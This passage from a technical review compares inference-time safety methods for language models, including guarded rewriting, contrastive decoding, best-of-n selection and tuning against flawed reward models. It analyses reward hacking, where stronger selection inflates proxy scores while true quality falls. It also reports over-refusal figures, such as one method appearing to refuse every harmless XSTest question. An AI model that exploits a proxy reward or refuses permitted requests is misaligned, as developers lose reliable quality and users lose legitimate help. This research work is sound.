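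In the main experiment, b was 40 and N was 5. The base model was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and the questions came from BeaverTails. The guard, a classifier with 13 billion parameters, was also used to score the finished responses and calculate the harmful response rate. GPT-4o judged quality by comparing each response with one it had written itself. The researchers turned its verdicts into a win rate from 0 to 100, counting a decisive verdict three times as much as a slight one.

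### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding steers a model away from the preferences of a second one, often called the amateur. Hu and colleagues used an uncensored version of the same Qwen model as the amateur, with instructions to obey every request. At each step, they subtracted α times the amateur's logits from the base model's logits. With a(x) for the amateur's probability of token x, the result is

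q(x) ∝ p(x)/a(x)^α.

They tested α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. (An appendix lists 0.1, 1 and 10 instead, but the reported results use the first set.)

As a side effect, this formula raises the sampling temperature where the two models agree. There, a(x) equals p(x), so the result is proportional to p(x)^(1−α), which is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/(1−α). Setting α = 0.5 acts like T = 2, and α = 0.75 like T = 4. At α = 1, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A sensible word with a probability of 0.5 under both models has a ratio of 1. A nonsensical token with a probability of one in a million under the base model and one in a billion under the amateur has a ratio of 1,000, so it gets a much higher score. Top-k and top-p sampling do not prevent this, because here they act on the adjusted scores.

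DExperts avoids this problem because its correction is zero wherever its two extra models agree. DSCD avoids its worst effects with a cutoff for unlikely tokens. Hu and colleagues describe neither safeguard.

### Intervening everywhere and only after detection

Without any intervention, the guard classified 12.28% of the responses as harmful. The table shows the results with the interventions. The last column is the average number of tokens the user waits for, counting the first buffer and every rewrite.

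| Intervention | Applied to | Harmful responses | Win rate | Tokens waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, α = 1 | Every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| ARGS, β = 10 | Every token | 11.59% | 53.12 | – |
| Resampling only (α = 0) | Rewritten text | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.2 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 0.25 | Rewritten text | 9.76% | 56.93 | 65.4 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 0.5 | Rewritten text | 9.17% | 57.70 | 65.5 |
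| Contrastive decoding, α = 0.75 | Rewritten text | 7.32% | 54.53 | 62.3 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 1 | Rewritten text | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.7 |
| ARGS, β = 10 | Rewritten text | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.1 |
| Written reflection | Rewritten text | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.1 |

Applying contrastive decoding to every token cut the win rate to almost zero. The quality score of responses that had been safe without any intervention also fell, from 64.5 to nearly 0. Hu and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate intervention ruins harmless text, but applying ARGS to every token still gave a win rate of 53. Their version of ARGS adds β times the guard's safety score to the logits of the ten most likely tokens and samples only from those ten, which keeps it from choosing nonsensical tokens. The collapse under contrastive decoding was therefore probably due more to its subtraction formula than to intervening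 on every token.

Even when applied only to the rewritten stretches, contrastive decoding at α = 1 lowered the win rate by nearly nine points compared with α = 0. Only a minority of responses can have needed a rewrite, so many of the rewritten ones must have become much worse. Using contrastive decoding selectively mostly just reduced the number of responses it made worse.

The row for α = 0 is a zero-strength control, which the RAD experiments lacked. Going back and sampling again without guidance reduced the harmful response rate from 12.28% to 10.06%. Contrastive decoding at α = 1 reduced it to 4.57%, so guidance accounts for about 70% of the total reduction. The control is less exact for ARGS because its rewrites used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7.

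A method applied everywhere produces one response, while the selective version can rewrite a stretch of text up to five times, with the guard checking each attempt. This may be why ARGS barely reduced harm when applied everywhere but nearly halved it when applied only after the guard detected harm.

Resampling alone rescued fewer than one in five of the harmful responses, which suggests that a new stretch after the same opening usually goes the same way. Going back a short distance also gives a different distribution of responses from starting again. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, propose a similar method that goes back one claim at a time. They state a theorem that it gives the same distribution as drawing complete responses until one is safe, but a small example shows that this is not true of the algorithm they describe. Suppose a response opens with A or B, which are equally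 likely and harmless in themselves. The base model always finishes safely after A but only one time in ten after B. Discarding unsafe responses and starting again leaves B in 0.05/0.55, or 9%, of the results. Going back only to the end of the opening leaves B in 50% of them, because B stays in place even though each new attempt after it has a 90% chance of failing.

### The model's reflection on its own draft

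The third kind of guidance, which Hu and colleagues call introspection, changes the text that the model continues from rather than the probabilities. After detecting harm, the system gives the model the user's question and the model's draft, with a warning that the draft may be inappropriate, and prompts it for a brief self-criticism that begins with a fixed apology. The system then puts this criticism in the empty buffer, and the model continues from there.

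The full method's harmful response rate of 4.53% is practically the same as that of contrastive decoding at α = 1, but its win rate is six points higher. Much of the effect comes from the apology. Inserting the opening words of the apology without asking for a reflection reduced the rate to 6.09%, compared with 10.06% for plain resampling. Asking for a reflection without prescribing its first words gave 5.79%. A version that began with "wait" instead of an apology did about as well as the full method, at 4.44%.

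The apology stays in the response, although Hu and colleagues describe the correction as invisible to the user. In one published example, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery, and the answer breaks off mid-sentence, then continues with an apology and advice on preventing slipping. In another, about how to find where someone lives, the response contains three apologies. The win rate presumably reflects some of this awkwardness, but the paper reports no separate rate of refusals to harmless questions.

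Hu and colleagues chose the "best" settings for the other two methods from the same results they used for the comparison, and they name no separate data for tuning. The resulting bias is probably small because there were so few settings to choose from, and it favors the older methods, although the researchers also tried several versions of their own prompt on this dataset. The range of settings is a bigger concern. They tested ARGS at β = 0.1, 1 and 10 and chose 10, the highest, so a higher value might have done better. They also chose the highest α for contrastive decoding. At α = 0.75, its win rate was within 1.5 points of introspection's, though with more harm.

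### The detector as a second strength setting

A selective method has one setting for how strongly it intervenes and another for how readily its detector responds. A sensitive detector with mild guidance may leave as much harm as an insensitive one with strong guidance, but alter a different set of responses. CARE's guard returns only yes or no, so its threshold is fixed in the experiments. C-SafeGen has an adjustable threshold and rewrites a claim unless the guard's probability for "safe" exceeds its highest probability for any unsafe category by a chosen margin. Kang and colleagues found that raising the margin consistently lowered the measured risk, but they did not report how it affected helpfulness.

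The detector's errors also limit what any guidance can achieve. Suppose the guard catches 80% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms. The base model's true harm rate would then be 12.28/0.8, or about 15.4%, and the guard would miss 3.1 percentage points of that. Introspection would leave those responses unchanged, so the true rate would fall to about 7.6%, not the reported 4.5%. Because the same guard detects and scores harm, the experiment cannot measure these misses.

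As with the value filter, false alarms accumulate over a response. If each of CARE's 15 checks on a 300-token response had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 14% of harmless responses would trigger at least one rewrite. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeSpec* that scores for single steps are noisy, so a system that refuses at the first alarm will turn down harmless requests. SafeSpec instead goes back a step, inserts a reminder to check for harm and keeps the safest of several new continuations.

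A fixed refusal after detection would have been a useful baseline for CARE. It needs no rewriting and would score close to zero on a harm measure that uses the same guard. It is unclear how much quality it would lose compared with introspection, which often turns an answer into a partial refusal anyway. Hu and colleagues mention a fixed refusal only as a possible fallback when all attempts fail.

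### Helpfulness in three other studies

The review by Si and colleagues includes ROSE, a contrastive method that, unlike CARE, intervenes at every step of every response. It runs the base model a second time with a prompt that encourages bad behavior and subtracts the resulting logits. The table shows the change from the base model to ROSE. Another language model rated, from 1 to 10, the answers to MT-Bench and Alpaca, two sets of open-ended questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

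| Model | Harmful requests refused | MT-Bench | Alpaca | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% → 82.5% | 8.18 → 7.16 | 8.43 → 7.38 | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5% → 99.0% | 6.96 → 6.68 | 7.87 → 7.31 | 23.7% → 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% → 83.0% | 7.50 → 7.81 | 7.73 → 7.73 | 45.4% → 28.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% → 70.0% | 8.95 → 8.29 | 8.92 → 8.89 | 63.8% → 48.8% |

The review found that output methods generally reduce usefulness only slightly, which fits DoLa, the other such method in the tests, better than ROSE. DoLa compares a model's layers to make answers more truthful, and changed most scores only slightly. ROSE lowered Mistral 7B's scores by about a point on both sets of open-ended questions and lowered the two Llama 3.1 models' MMLU scores by 15 to 17 percentage points. It also made those two models refuse fewer harmful requests. The researchers suspect that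 the prompt fails to bring out unsafe behavior in Llama 3, which would leave little to subtract. They ran ROSE at its original settings, so a weaker setting might have preserved more of the MMLU score.

The CARE experiments counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which makes some of the figures doubtful. SAGE, a prompting method that asks the model to assess safety before answering, appeared to refuse every harmless question in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Yet it raised Mistral 7B's MT-Bench score to 9.05. The phrases include "harmful" and "illegal", which a safety assessment would often contain, so many of the responses counted as refusals may not have been refusals.

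Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller loss in *SAFEINFER*. Their method also intervenes in every response, in two stages. First, it averages the model's activations over examples of safe answers to harmful questions and adds this average, multiplied by γ, to the activations during generation. Second, it trains a copy of the model on about 100 harmful answers. For each candidate token, it takes the higher of the two models' probabilities, rescales the results, multiplies them by 0.99 and subtracts them from the first model's output.

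On Llama 2 7B Chat, SafeInfer reduced the share of harmful responses to AdvBench requests from 20.0% to 2.7%. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.5%, and the score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 22.3% to 22.1%. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 17.8% to 20.1%, compared with 80.3% for an earlier method, SafeDecoding. Intervening everywhere can therefore do little harm to performance on these measures. But most of them are based on short or multiple-choice answers, which would reveal little of the damage to long responses that the CARE win rate captures.

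Banerjee and colleagues chose γ = 0.5 from a sweep because harm and over-refusal were both lowest there, and they don't mention separate tuning data. The examples for both stages came from the harmful questions in HarmEval, their own benchmark, so the fall from 21.6% to 1.1% on HarmEval is weaker evidence than the results on other datasets. Base rates also differ between studies. Si and colleagues report that the same Llama 2 model refuses 40% of harmless XSTest questions, more than twice the figure in the SafeInfer paper.

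GGRO, the method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also intervenes selectively, but in response to uncertainty rather than harm. When the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold, GGRO starts a new segment. It chooses the segment's first token using the reward model's gradient, which indicates how changing a token would affect the reward. The base model then continues until the next uncertain point. GGRO repeats this up to eight times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

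On Llama 3.1 8B, GGRO reduced the success rate of an attack designed to weaken refusals from 54.0% to 26.2%. It also reduced refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 6.0% to 3.6% and raised a helpfulness score from 8.03 to 8.75 out of 10. Helpfulness can improve along with safety because the reward model scores general quality, whereas CARE's guard detects only harm. The gains were smaller on a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, where the attack's success rate fell from 67.8% to 59.4%.

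The researchers also varied the entropy threshold on 100 harmful prompts. Between 0.5 and 1.5, attack success stayed at 25% to 26%, while the share of inserted tokens fell from 16.2% to 9.7%. At 2.0, attack success rose to 38%. The main results use 1.5 for the safety and helpfulness tests but 2.0 for the reasoning tests, where the higher threshold saves time, so a deployed system with a single threshold could not have both the reported safety and the reported speed.

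Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of danger. In the earlier example, the insult has a probability of 50%, but the entropy is only 1.14 nats, so GGRO with a threshold of 1.5 would not intervene at that step. (With only four options, entropy cannot exceed 1.39 nats.) The reward model might still reject the finished segment, but only if an alternative scored higher.

### What going back costs in time

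In CARE, every user waits for the first 40 tokens, and each rewrite adds 40 more. Individual waits vary widely around the table's averages of 57 to 66 tokens. Most users see text after 40 tokens, while someone whose response fails all five attempts waits for 240. These token counts also exclude the guard's running time, and the guard was nearly twice as large as the model it monitored.

To reduce this overhead, Hu and colleagues tested a version that goes back once and then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the response without further checks. At α = 1, it had a harmful response rate of 3.54% and a win rate of 45.4, compared with 4.57% and 49.6 for the full version. Its reported average wait is 39.9 tokens, which apparently excludes the rewrite. If about 12% of responses needed a rewrite, the average would be about 45.

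A longer buffer seems to help more than extra attempts. Lengthening the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens, with introspection and a single attempt, cut the harmful response rate to about 1%. Allowing up to 28 attempts with a 20-token buffer left it at about 4.5%. This makes sense if harmful content starts early in the response, because a longer buffer lets the system remove more of the opening. However, the reported average wait for the 60-token buffer is about 120 tokens, which would mean every response needed a rewrite. Either the guard triggered far more often than the base model's harm rate suggests, or the figure is a maximum.

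How much text must stay hidden depends on how early the detector responds. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks each sentence. On BeaverTails, it first flagged a response as unsafe after reading 27% of it on average. Stopping there saved an average of 64 tokens, which implies that the flag typically came after about 23 tokens. A 40-token buffer would still hold the entire draft at that point, so going back would mean starting again. When harm appears later, the user may already have read part of the passage that led to it.

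Running the guard need not add much delay. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores each token while the language model generates the next one, so it slows the output only if it takes longer than the model. With 64 responses in parallel, it takes 23.7 milliseconds to score one new token in each, so it can keep up with a model that writes up to about 42 tokens per second in each response. Rewriting still adds time, though less than generating many complete responses. Kang and colleagues measured about 7 seconds per response for their claim-by-claim method, or under 5 seconds when the guard reused stored computations. Generating ten complete responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds.

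## Best-of-n sampling and tuning strength when the reward model is flawed

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses from the base model, scores each for safety with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It is slower than most of the methods so far, but it is the simplest form of reward guidance and the easiest to analyze. The strength setting is n, and n = 1 is the base model itself. The method does not need access to logits, and the reward model only has to score complete responses.

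Suppose 16% of a base model's responses are unsafe and the reward model always ranks safe responses above unsafe ones. If every prompt has the same 16% risk, best-of-4 sampling returns an unsafe response only 0.07% of the time. But if the model always answers 16% of prompts unsafely and the rest safely, no value of n helps. Real reward models make mistakes, and each extra response is another chance to pick one that the reward model overrates, so raising n beyond some point can make the output worse.

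### How far selection moves the output

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model has a simple formula. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so each score can be replaced by its percentile u, the share of the base model's responses that score lower. The base model's own percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles is below u only if all n are, which has probability u^n, so the winner's percentile has density n·u^(n−1). The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, and therefore

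KL = ln n + (n−1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that no single response is likely. Without those assumptions, the formula is only an upper limit, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. In the original four-token example, the highest-scoring token has a probability of 0.50, so the divergence cannot exceed −ln 0.50, or 0.69 nats, at any n. The formula overestimates the divergence even more when the reward model only separates safe responses from unsafe ones. If 84% of responses are safe and ties are broken at random, the limit is −ln 0.84, or 0.17 nats, less than a tenth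 of the formula's value at n = 16.

Best-of-n needs a lot of computation to reach large divergences, because doubling a large n doubles the computation but adds only about 0.69 nats. In the earlier example, token-by-token guidance at β = 5 moved a 100-step response about 10 nats, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses to move that far. The computation required therefore gives best-of-n some protection against over-optimization, which token-level guidance lacks because it takes little computation.

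### The soft and Poisson versions

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses, but it chooses among them at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score), so it has two settings to tune instead of one. At λ = 0, all n responses are equally likely to be chosen, so the output follows the base model. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If two responses score 0.9 and 0.7, setting λ = 5 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance. For a fixed λ, the output distribution approaches the exponential formula for whole responses as n increases, which makes soft best-of-n a practical way to approximate that formula.

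Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose best-of-Poisson. The method draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, its only setting, then adds one and runs best-of-n with the result as n. They calculate that its KL divergence is at most about 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average percentile.

Ordinary best-of-n is almost as good. At n = 16, the winner's average percentile is 16/17, or 94.1%. The exponential formula reaches that average at 1.833 nats, only 0.002 nats less than best-of-n. The practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is finer control at low strength. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 moves the output by 0.19 nats, whereas μ can be set to reach any strength in between. But the amount of computation varies from prompt to prompt. With μ = 15, the method usually draws between 8 and 24 responses.

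### What reward models get wrong

Reward models have systematic flaws as well as random errors. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied ten open reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Token rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer. The scores also depended on how the question was framed, and the models overvalued common tokens. The models gave systematically low scores to references to groups such as Black people and Jews, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful text.

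Always choosing the highest-scoring response can turn a small bias like this into a large one. Suppose half of a model's responses mention a certain group, and the reward model scores those responses 0.02 lower than the rest, with no other differences in score. Best-of-16 will return a response that mentions the group only if all 16 samples do, which happens on average once in 65,536 prompts. Soft best-of-n with λ = 1 would still mention the group in about 49.5% of its responses. Real scores vary for many other reasons, so the effect would be weaker in practice.

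Random errors cause a different problem, known in auctions as the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the response with the highest score is often one that the reward model overrated. If 16 equally good responses have scores with normally distributed errors of typical size 0.12, the figure for RAD's reward model, the highest score will be about 0.21 too high on average. With 1,000 responses, it will be about 0.39 too high.

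A response with an inflated score is not necessarily worse than the others. In this example the 16 responses are equally good, so picking the one with the highest score wastes computation but doesn't lower quality. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those ranked slightly below them. This can happen if a reward model gives higher scores to responses with more of some feature, such as a confident tone or long disclaimers, that helps in moderation but does damage in excess.

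### When stronger selection lowers quality

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, the score the method uses, from the true reward, the quality the developer wants. They define inference-time reward hacking for any method whose strength setting raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some threshold, which they call the hacking threshold, the average true reward is lower than at the threshold even though the average proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

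They illustrate this with an artificial example that can be solved exactly. The proxy reward is the percentile u, and the true reward is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. True quality therefore rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward under best-of-n is

n/[0.0294 · (n + 12)(n + 13)].

The table shows the results for several values of n.

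| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.187 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.647 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 0.679 | 1.57 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.669 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.372 | 3.17 |
| 156 | 0.994 | 0.187 | 4.06 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.121 | 4.55 |

True quality peaks at n = 12 and n = 13, which tie. At n = 156, it is back to the base model's level, so the method uses 156 times the computation for no gain in quality. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it does not reveal the decline. Every setting beyond the peak is worse than the peak on quality, divergence and computation. Below the peak, quality trades off against divergence and computation. For example, n = 8 achieves 95% of the maximum quality with two-thirds of the computation of n = 12.

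Khalaf and colleagues also state a general theorem with two conditions. First, raising the strength must shift probability toward higher-scoring responses, so that the ratio of a response's probability at the stronger setting to its probability at the weaker one always increases with its score. Second, the rate at which a response's log-probability changes with strength must also increase with its score. If both conditions hold, then for any bounded true reward, average true quality either moves in one direction as strength rises or has exactly one turning point. Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson meet both conditions.

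This conclusion is too broad. Suppose the true reward at percentile u is u − u^10 + u^100, which stays between 0 and 1. Quality rises up to about the 77th percentile, falls until about the 97th and then rises again. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is

n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100).

The value rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26 and reaches 0.58 at n = 100, so it has two turning points. The published proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function being averaged changes with the strength setting.

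A narrower version does hold. Write r(u) for the true reward at percentile u and r′(u) for its slope. The average true reward under best-of-n then changes with n at the rate

∫ r′(u) · (−ln u) · u^n du.

Here only u^n depends on n, so the result about averages applies, and the rate cannot change sign more often than r′(u) does. If true quality has at most one turning point as the score rises, then average true quality has at most one as n rises. This covers the common worry that a reward model is helpful up to a point but misleading at the highest scores, though not reward models with several separate flaws.

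When there is at most one turning point, four patterns are possible.

| Pattern | True quality as strength rises | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Keeps rising | The strongest affordable |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | The turning point |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Either the weakest or the strongest |
| Immediate decline | Falls from the start | No guidance |

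Khalaf and colleagues link the patterns to how true quality changes with the score at each end of the ranking. For instance, they predict reward hacking when true quality rises with the score among the lowest-scored responses and falls with it among the highest-scored. The top end is the better guide in practice because n cannot go below 1, and any improvement from avoiding the very worst responses may already be over at that point.

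### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the best setting from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then looks for the strength at which a small increase would leave average true quality unchanged. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

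The term 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 16, that percentile is 93.9%. Raising n slightly shifts probability from responses below this point to those above it, and the integral measures whether this improves true quality. In the artificial example, the solution is √156, or about 12.5, which matches the peak in the table.

The calibration happens once and needs no access to the language model's probabilities. It also needs no new text for each value of n, because it can reweight the same scored responses. However, the condition holds at a minimum of average true quality as well as a maximum, so HedgeTune could return the worst setting under reward grokking. Calculating average true quality at every candidate n from the same data would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

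The true scores are harder to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge or a reward model that is too expensive to run on every request. For safety, the equivalent would be careful harm labels from people or a strong judge. The number of labels needed grows with n, because best-of-n depends on a small group of top-scoring responses when n is high. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 1,000 randomly drawn calibration responses are equivalent to about 121 independent best-of-n outputs at n = 16 and about 8 at n = 256. It would make sense to label extra responses from the top of the ranking, where the data are sparsest and the reward model is most likely to mislead.

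HedgeTune also guarantees less than the value filter's calibration, which limited the average rate of false interventions for any estimator. HedgeTune optimizes average quality, so the setting it selects may be too strong for some prompts.

The first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, generated by a small Pythia model. The researchers treated a reward model's scores as the true reward and created flawed proxies by reversing their relation to the true reward for the top 5% to 20% of responses. The true reward under best-of-n and best-of-Poisson rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peaks. Even when only the top 5% was wrong, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. This is plausible because 50 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the top 5%.

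The second experiment used reward models with naturally occurring flaws. AlpacaRM, a larger reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true scores. The researchers trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences. In half of the training sets, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million in all, which would be impractical for people to label.

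Reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies, true quality fell from the start, so n = 1 was best. With others, quality fell or stayed flat and then rose at high n. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as n increased. This helps a developer who is unsure which n to use, although they still have to choose a suitable λ. The one-turning-point theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and HedgeTune's usual estimates reportedly become numerically unstable for it.

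Khalaf and colleagues later tested the method on difficult multiple-choice questions, using reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, and again found that it reduced reward hacking. The true reward in all these experiments was either a preference score or the correctness of an answer, and none of them measured harm.

### Changing the scores instead of the strength

A developer can also make the reward model harder to exploit. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, report that reward hacking also affects methods that guide each token, and that capping the reward reduces it. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the exponential formula can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(βB). The researchers prove that the best scheme under this cap gives reward B to every response above a certain quality threshold and 0 to those below.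 In practice, they smooth the threshold because small errors near it would otherwise switch the reward between 0 and B.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF prompts, their scheme raised the average reward from 3.23 to 3.33 for ARGS and from 3.09 to 3.23 for controlled decoding, compared with 2.76 for the base model. GPT-4 rated the new responses at least as good as the old ones in 66.7% of comparisons for ARGS and 69.0% for controlled decoding. Ties count in the new scheme's favor, so two equally good methods would score above 50%, and the improvement is smaller than these percentages suggest. The researchers tested ordinary ARGS and controlled decoding and, for each, chose the best strength below the point where reward hacking began. They then used that strength for every variant, which favors the ordinary methods, though they tuned the new scheme's other settings separately.

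Another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar responses, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that this reduces reward hacking in best-of-n on reasoning tasks. The researchers expect the result to carry over to safety but did not test that.

How well such remedies work depends partly on how success is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replace average true reward with win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge would prefer the new response. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking under this measure, but they propose a variant that provably eliminates it. They also prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal for win rate. A method tuned for the highest average quality may therefore not be the one users prefer most often.

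### Tuning temperature and reward weight together

HedgeTune searches along a single line of settings. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino add temperature as a second dimension by sampling responses in proportion to

p^α · exp(βr),

where p is the base model's probability of a response, r is its reward and α plays the role of 1/T. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary reward guidance, and β = 0 leaves only the temperature change. At α = 0, the base model's preferences have no influence.

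The settings α and β interact. In the original four-token example, reward guidance at β = 5 reduces the insult's probability to 0.12%, and raising α from 1 to 2 reduces it further to 0.015%. But when the insult is the base model's most likely token, raising α from 1 to 2 increases its probability from 2.2% to 4.2%. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces it to 1.5%, but makes unlikely tokens more common. The best temperature for guided decoding can therefore differ from the best temperature without guidance.

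For long text, the method draws n responses from the base model and selects one with probability proportional to

exp[(α − 1) · ln p + βr].

The factor is α − 1 because the draws already follow p once. This changes the probabilities of whole responses, unlike changing the temperature at each token. To choose α and β, the researchers collect true rewards for a small calibration set and adjust both step by step to maximize the average true reward. Both can be any real number, so β can be negative.

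Their first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some with images. The base model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reads images as well as text. They paired it with artificial reward models that favored the correct answer at a chosen rate, from never to always. Since each answer is a single letter, they could calculate the probabilities exactly. They tuned the settings on 200 questions and tested them on the other 4,041.

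The base model alone answered 63.4% of the questions correctly with ordinary sampling and 66.1% with greedy decoding. Following only the reward model was exactly as accurate as the reward model itself, so it did very poorly when the reward model was inaccurate. The tuned combination of the two generally did better than either alone. The best α was close to zero when the reward model was accurate and larger when it was mediocre, which gave the base model's confidence more weight.

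The best β was negative when the reward model's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing on these questions. A reward model that usually picks a wrong answer is still informative, because its choice can be ruled out. On a question with two options, a reward model that is right 20% of the time becomes 80% accurate when reversed. If α is fixed at 1 and β cannot go below zero, a setup the researchers describe as essentially HedgeTune, the method can only ignore such a reward model and return to ordinary sampling.

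A negative β would be a drastic choice in a safety system, since it would steer the language model toward text that the reward model scores as unsafe. It could be justified only if the calibration labels were very reliable and the reward model was wrong in the same way on future prompts. A developer who found that the best β was negative would usually do better to replace the reward model.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and combined scores from four small language models. One model generated up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four scored every answer by its average log-probability per token, which avoids favoring short answers. The tuned combination picks the answer with the highest weighted score. The researchers tuned the four weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119. The table shows accuracy averaged over 20 to 200 answers per problem,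 and its last column shows the best of several versions of best-of-n.

| Model that generated the answers | One sampled answer | Tuned combination | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Tuning the weights added 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points to the best version of best-of-n for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi. Most of the improvement over a single answer came from selection itself, and much of it depended on Phi's scores. When Gemma generated the answers, the best weights Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino found were 33.9 for Phi's scores and almost zero for Gemma's own. Using Phi to grade up to 200 of Gemma's answers took more computation and was less accurate than taking a single answer from Phi, which solved 81.5% of the problems.

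Combining several scorers works best when they make different mistakes. Under a formula that assumes the scorers are equally reliable and equally correlated, four scorers that are each 84% accurate alone reach 97.7% together if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, four reach 89.7%, and even an unlimited number cannot exceed 92.1%. The disagreements that Christian and colleagues found between reward models therefore make an ensemble more useful, but averaging cannot remove a bias that the models share.

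Both tests measured accuracy, not harm. The researchers list toxicity and jailbreak resistance as topics for future work. Harm may be harder to tune for because harm labels depend on a judge, whereas arithmetic answers can be checked automatically. Harmful responses may also be rare, in which case 200 calibration prompts would produce few examples of them.

### Choosing the range of settings

Researchers can misjudge a reward model if they test values of n on only one side of the turning point. In the artificial example, a researcher who tested only n = 1, 4 and 8 would see true quality rise from 0.187 to 0.647 and might conclude that more responses are always better. Testing only n = 16, 64 and 256 would show quality falling from 0.669 to 0.121 and make the reward model look useless, although it can more than triple the base model's quality.

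The same thing can happen with real methods. The original RAD experiments stopped at β = 300 and showed no rise in toxicity. A rise appeared only in a later test, which used other prompts and went up to β = 500. The range of strengths tested for ARGS in the CARE experiments may also have ended too early.

Extending the range until quality falls is sensible, but it may be impractical if the flaw is rare. Suppose a reward model is misleading only about the top 0.1% of responses. Best-of-100 would include one of these responses for about 10% of prompts, and reaching 50% would take nearly 700 draws. The reward model could therefore look safe in a best-of-n test that ends at n = 100, yet a stronger method, such as strong token-by-token guidance, could often produce such responses.

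The turning point also moves when the reward model changes. In the experiments with small proxies, true quality peaked with some reward models, fell from the start with others and, in some cases, rose only at high n. A range of n chosen for one reward model may therefore miss the peak for another. If the researcher measures success with the same reward model that guides the output, the turning point won't show up in any range, because that score keeps rising.

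## The min-p dispute and equal tuning budgets

Testing more settings of one method than of another can make the first look better than it is. The dispute over min-p, a way of deciding which tokens a decoder may sample, is a clear example. The dispute concerns the quality and diversity of text, not harm, but comparisons of tunable decoding methods face the same statistical problem whatever the methods are meant to improve.

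### How min-p works

Like top-k and top-p sampling, min-p removes unlikely tokens before the decoder draws one. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a standalone sampling method.

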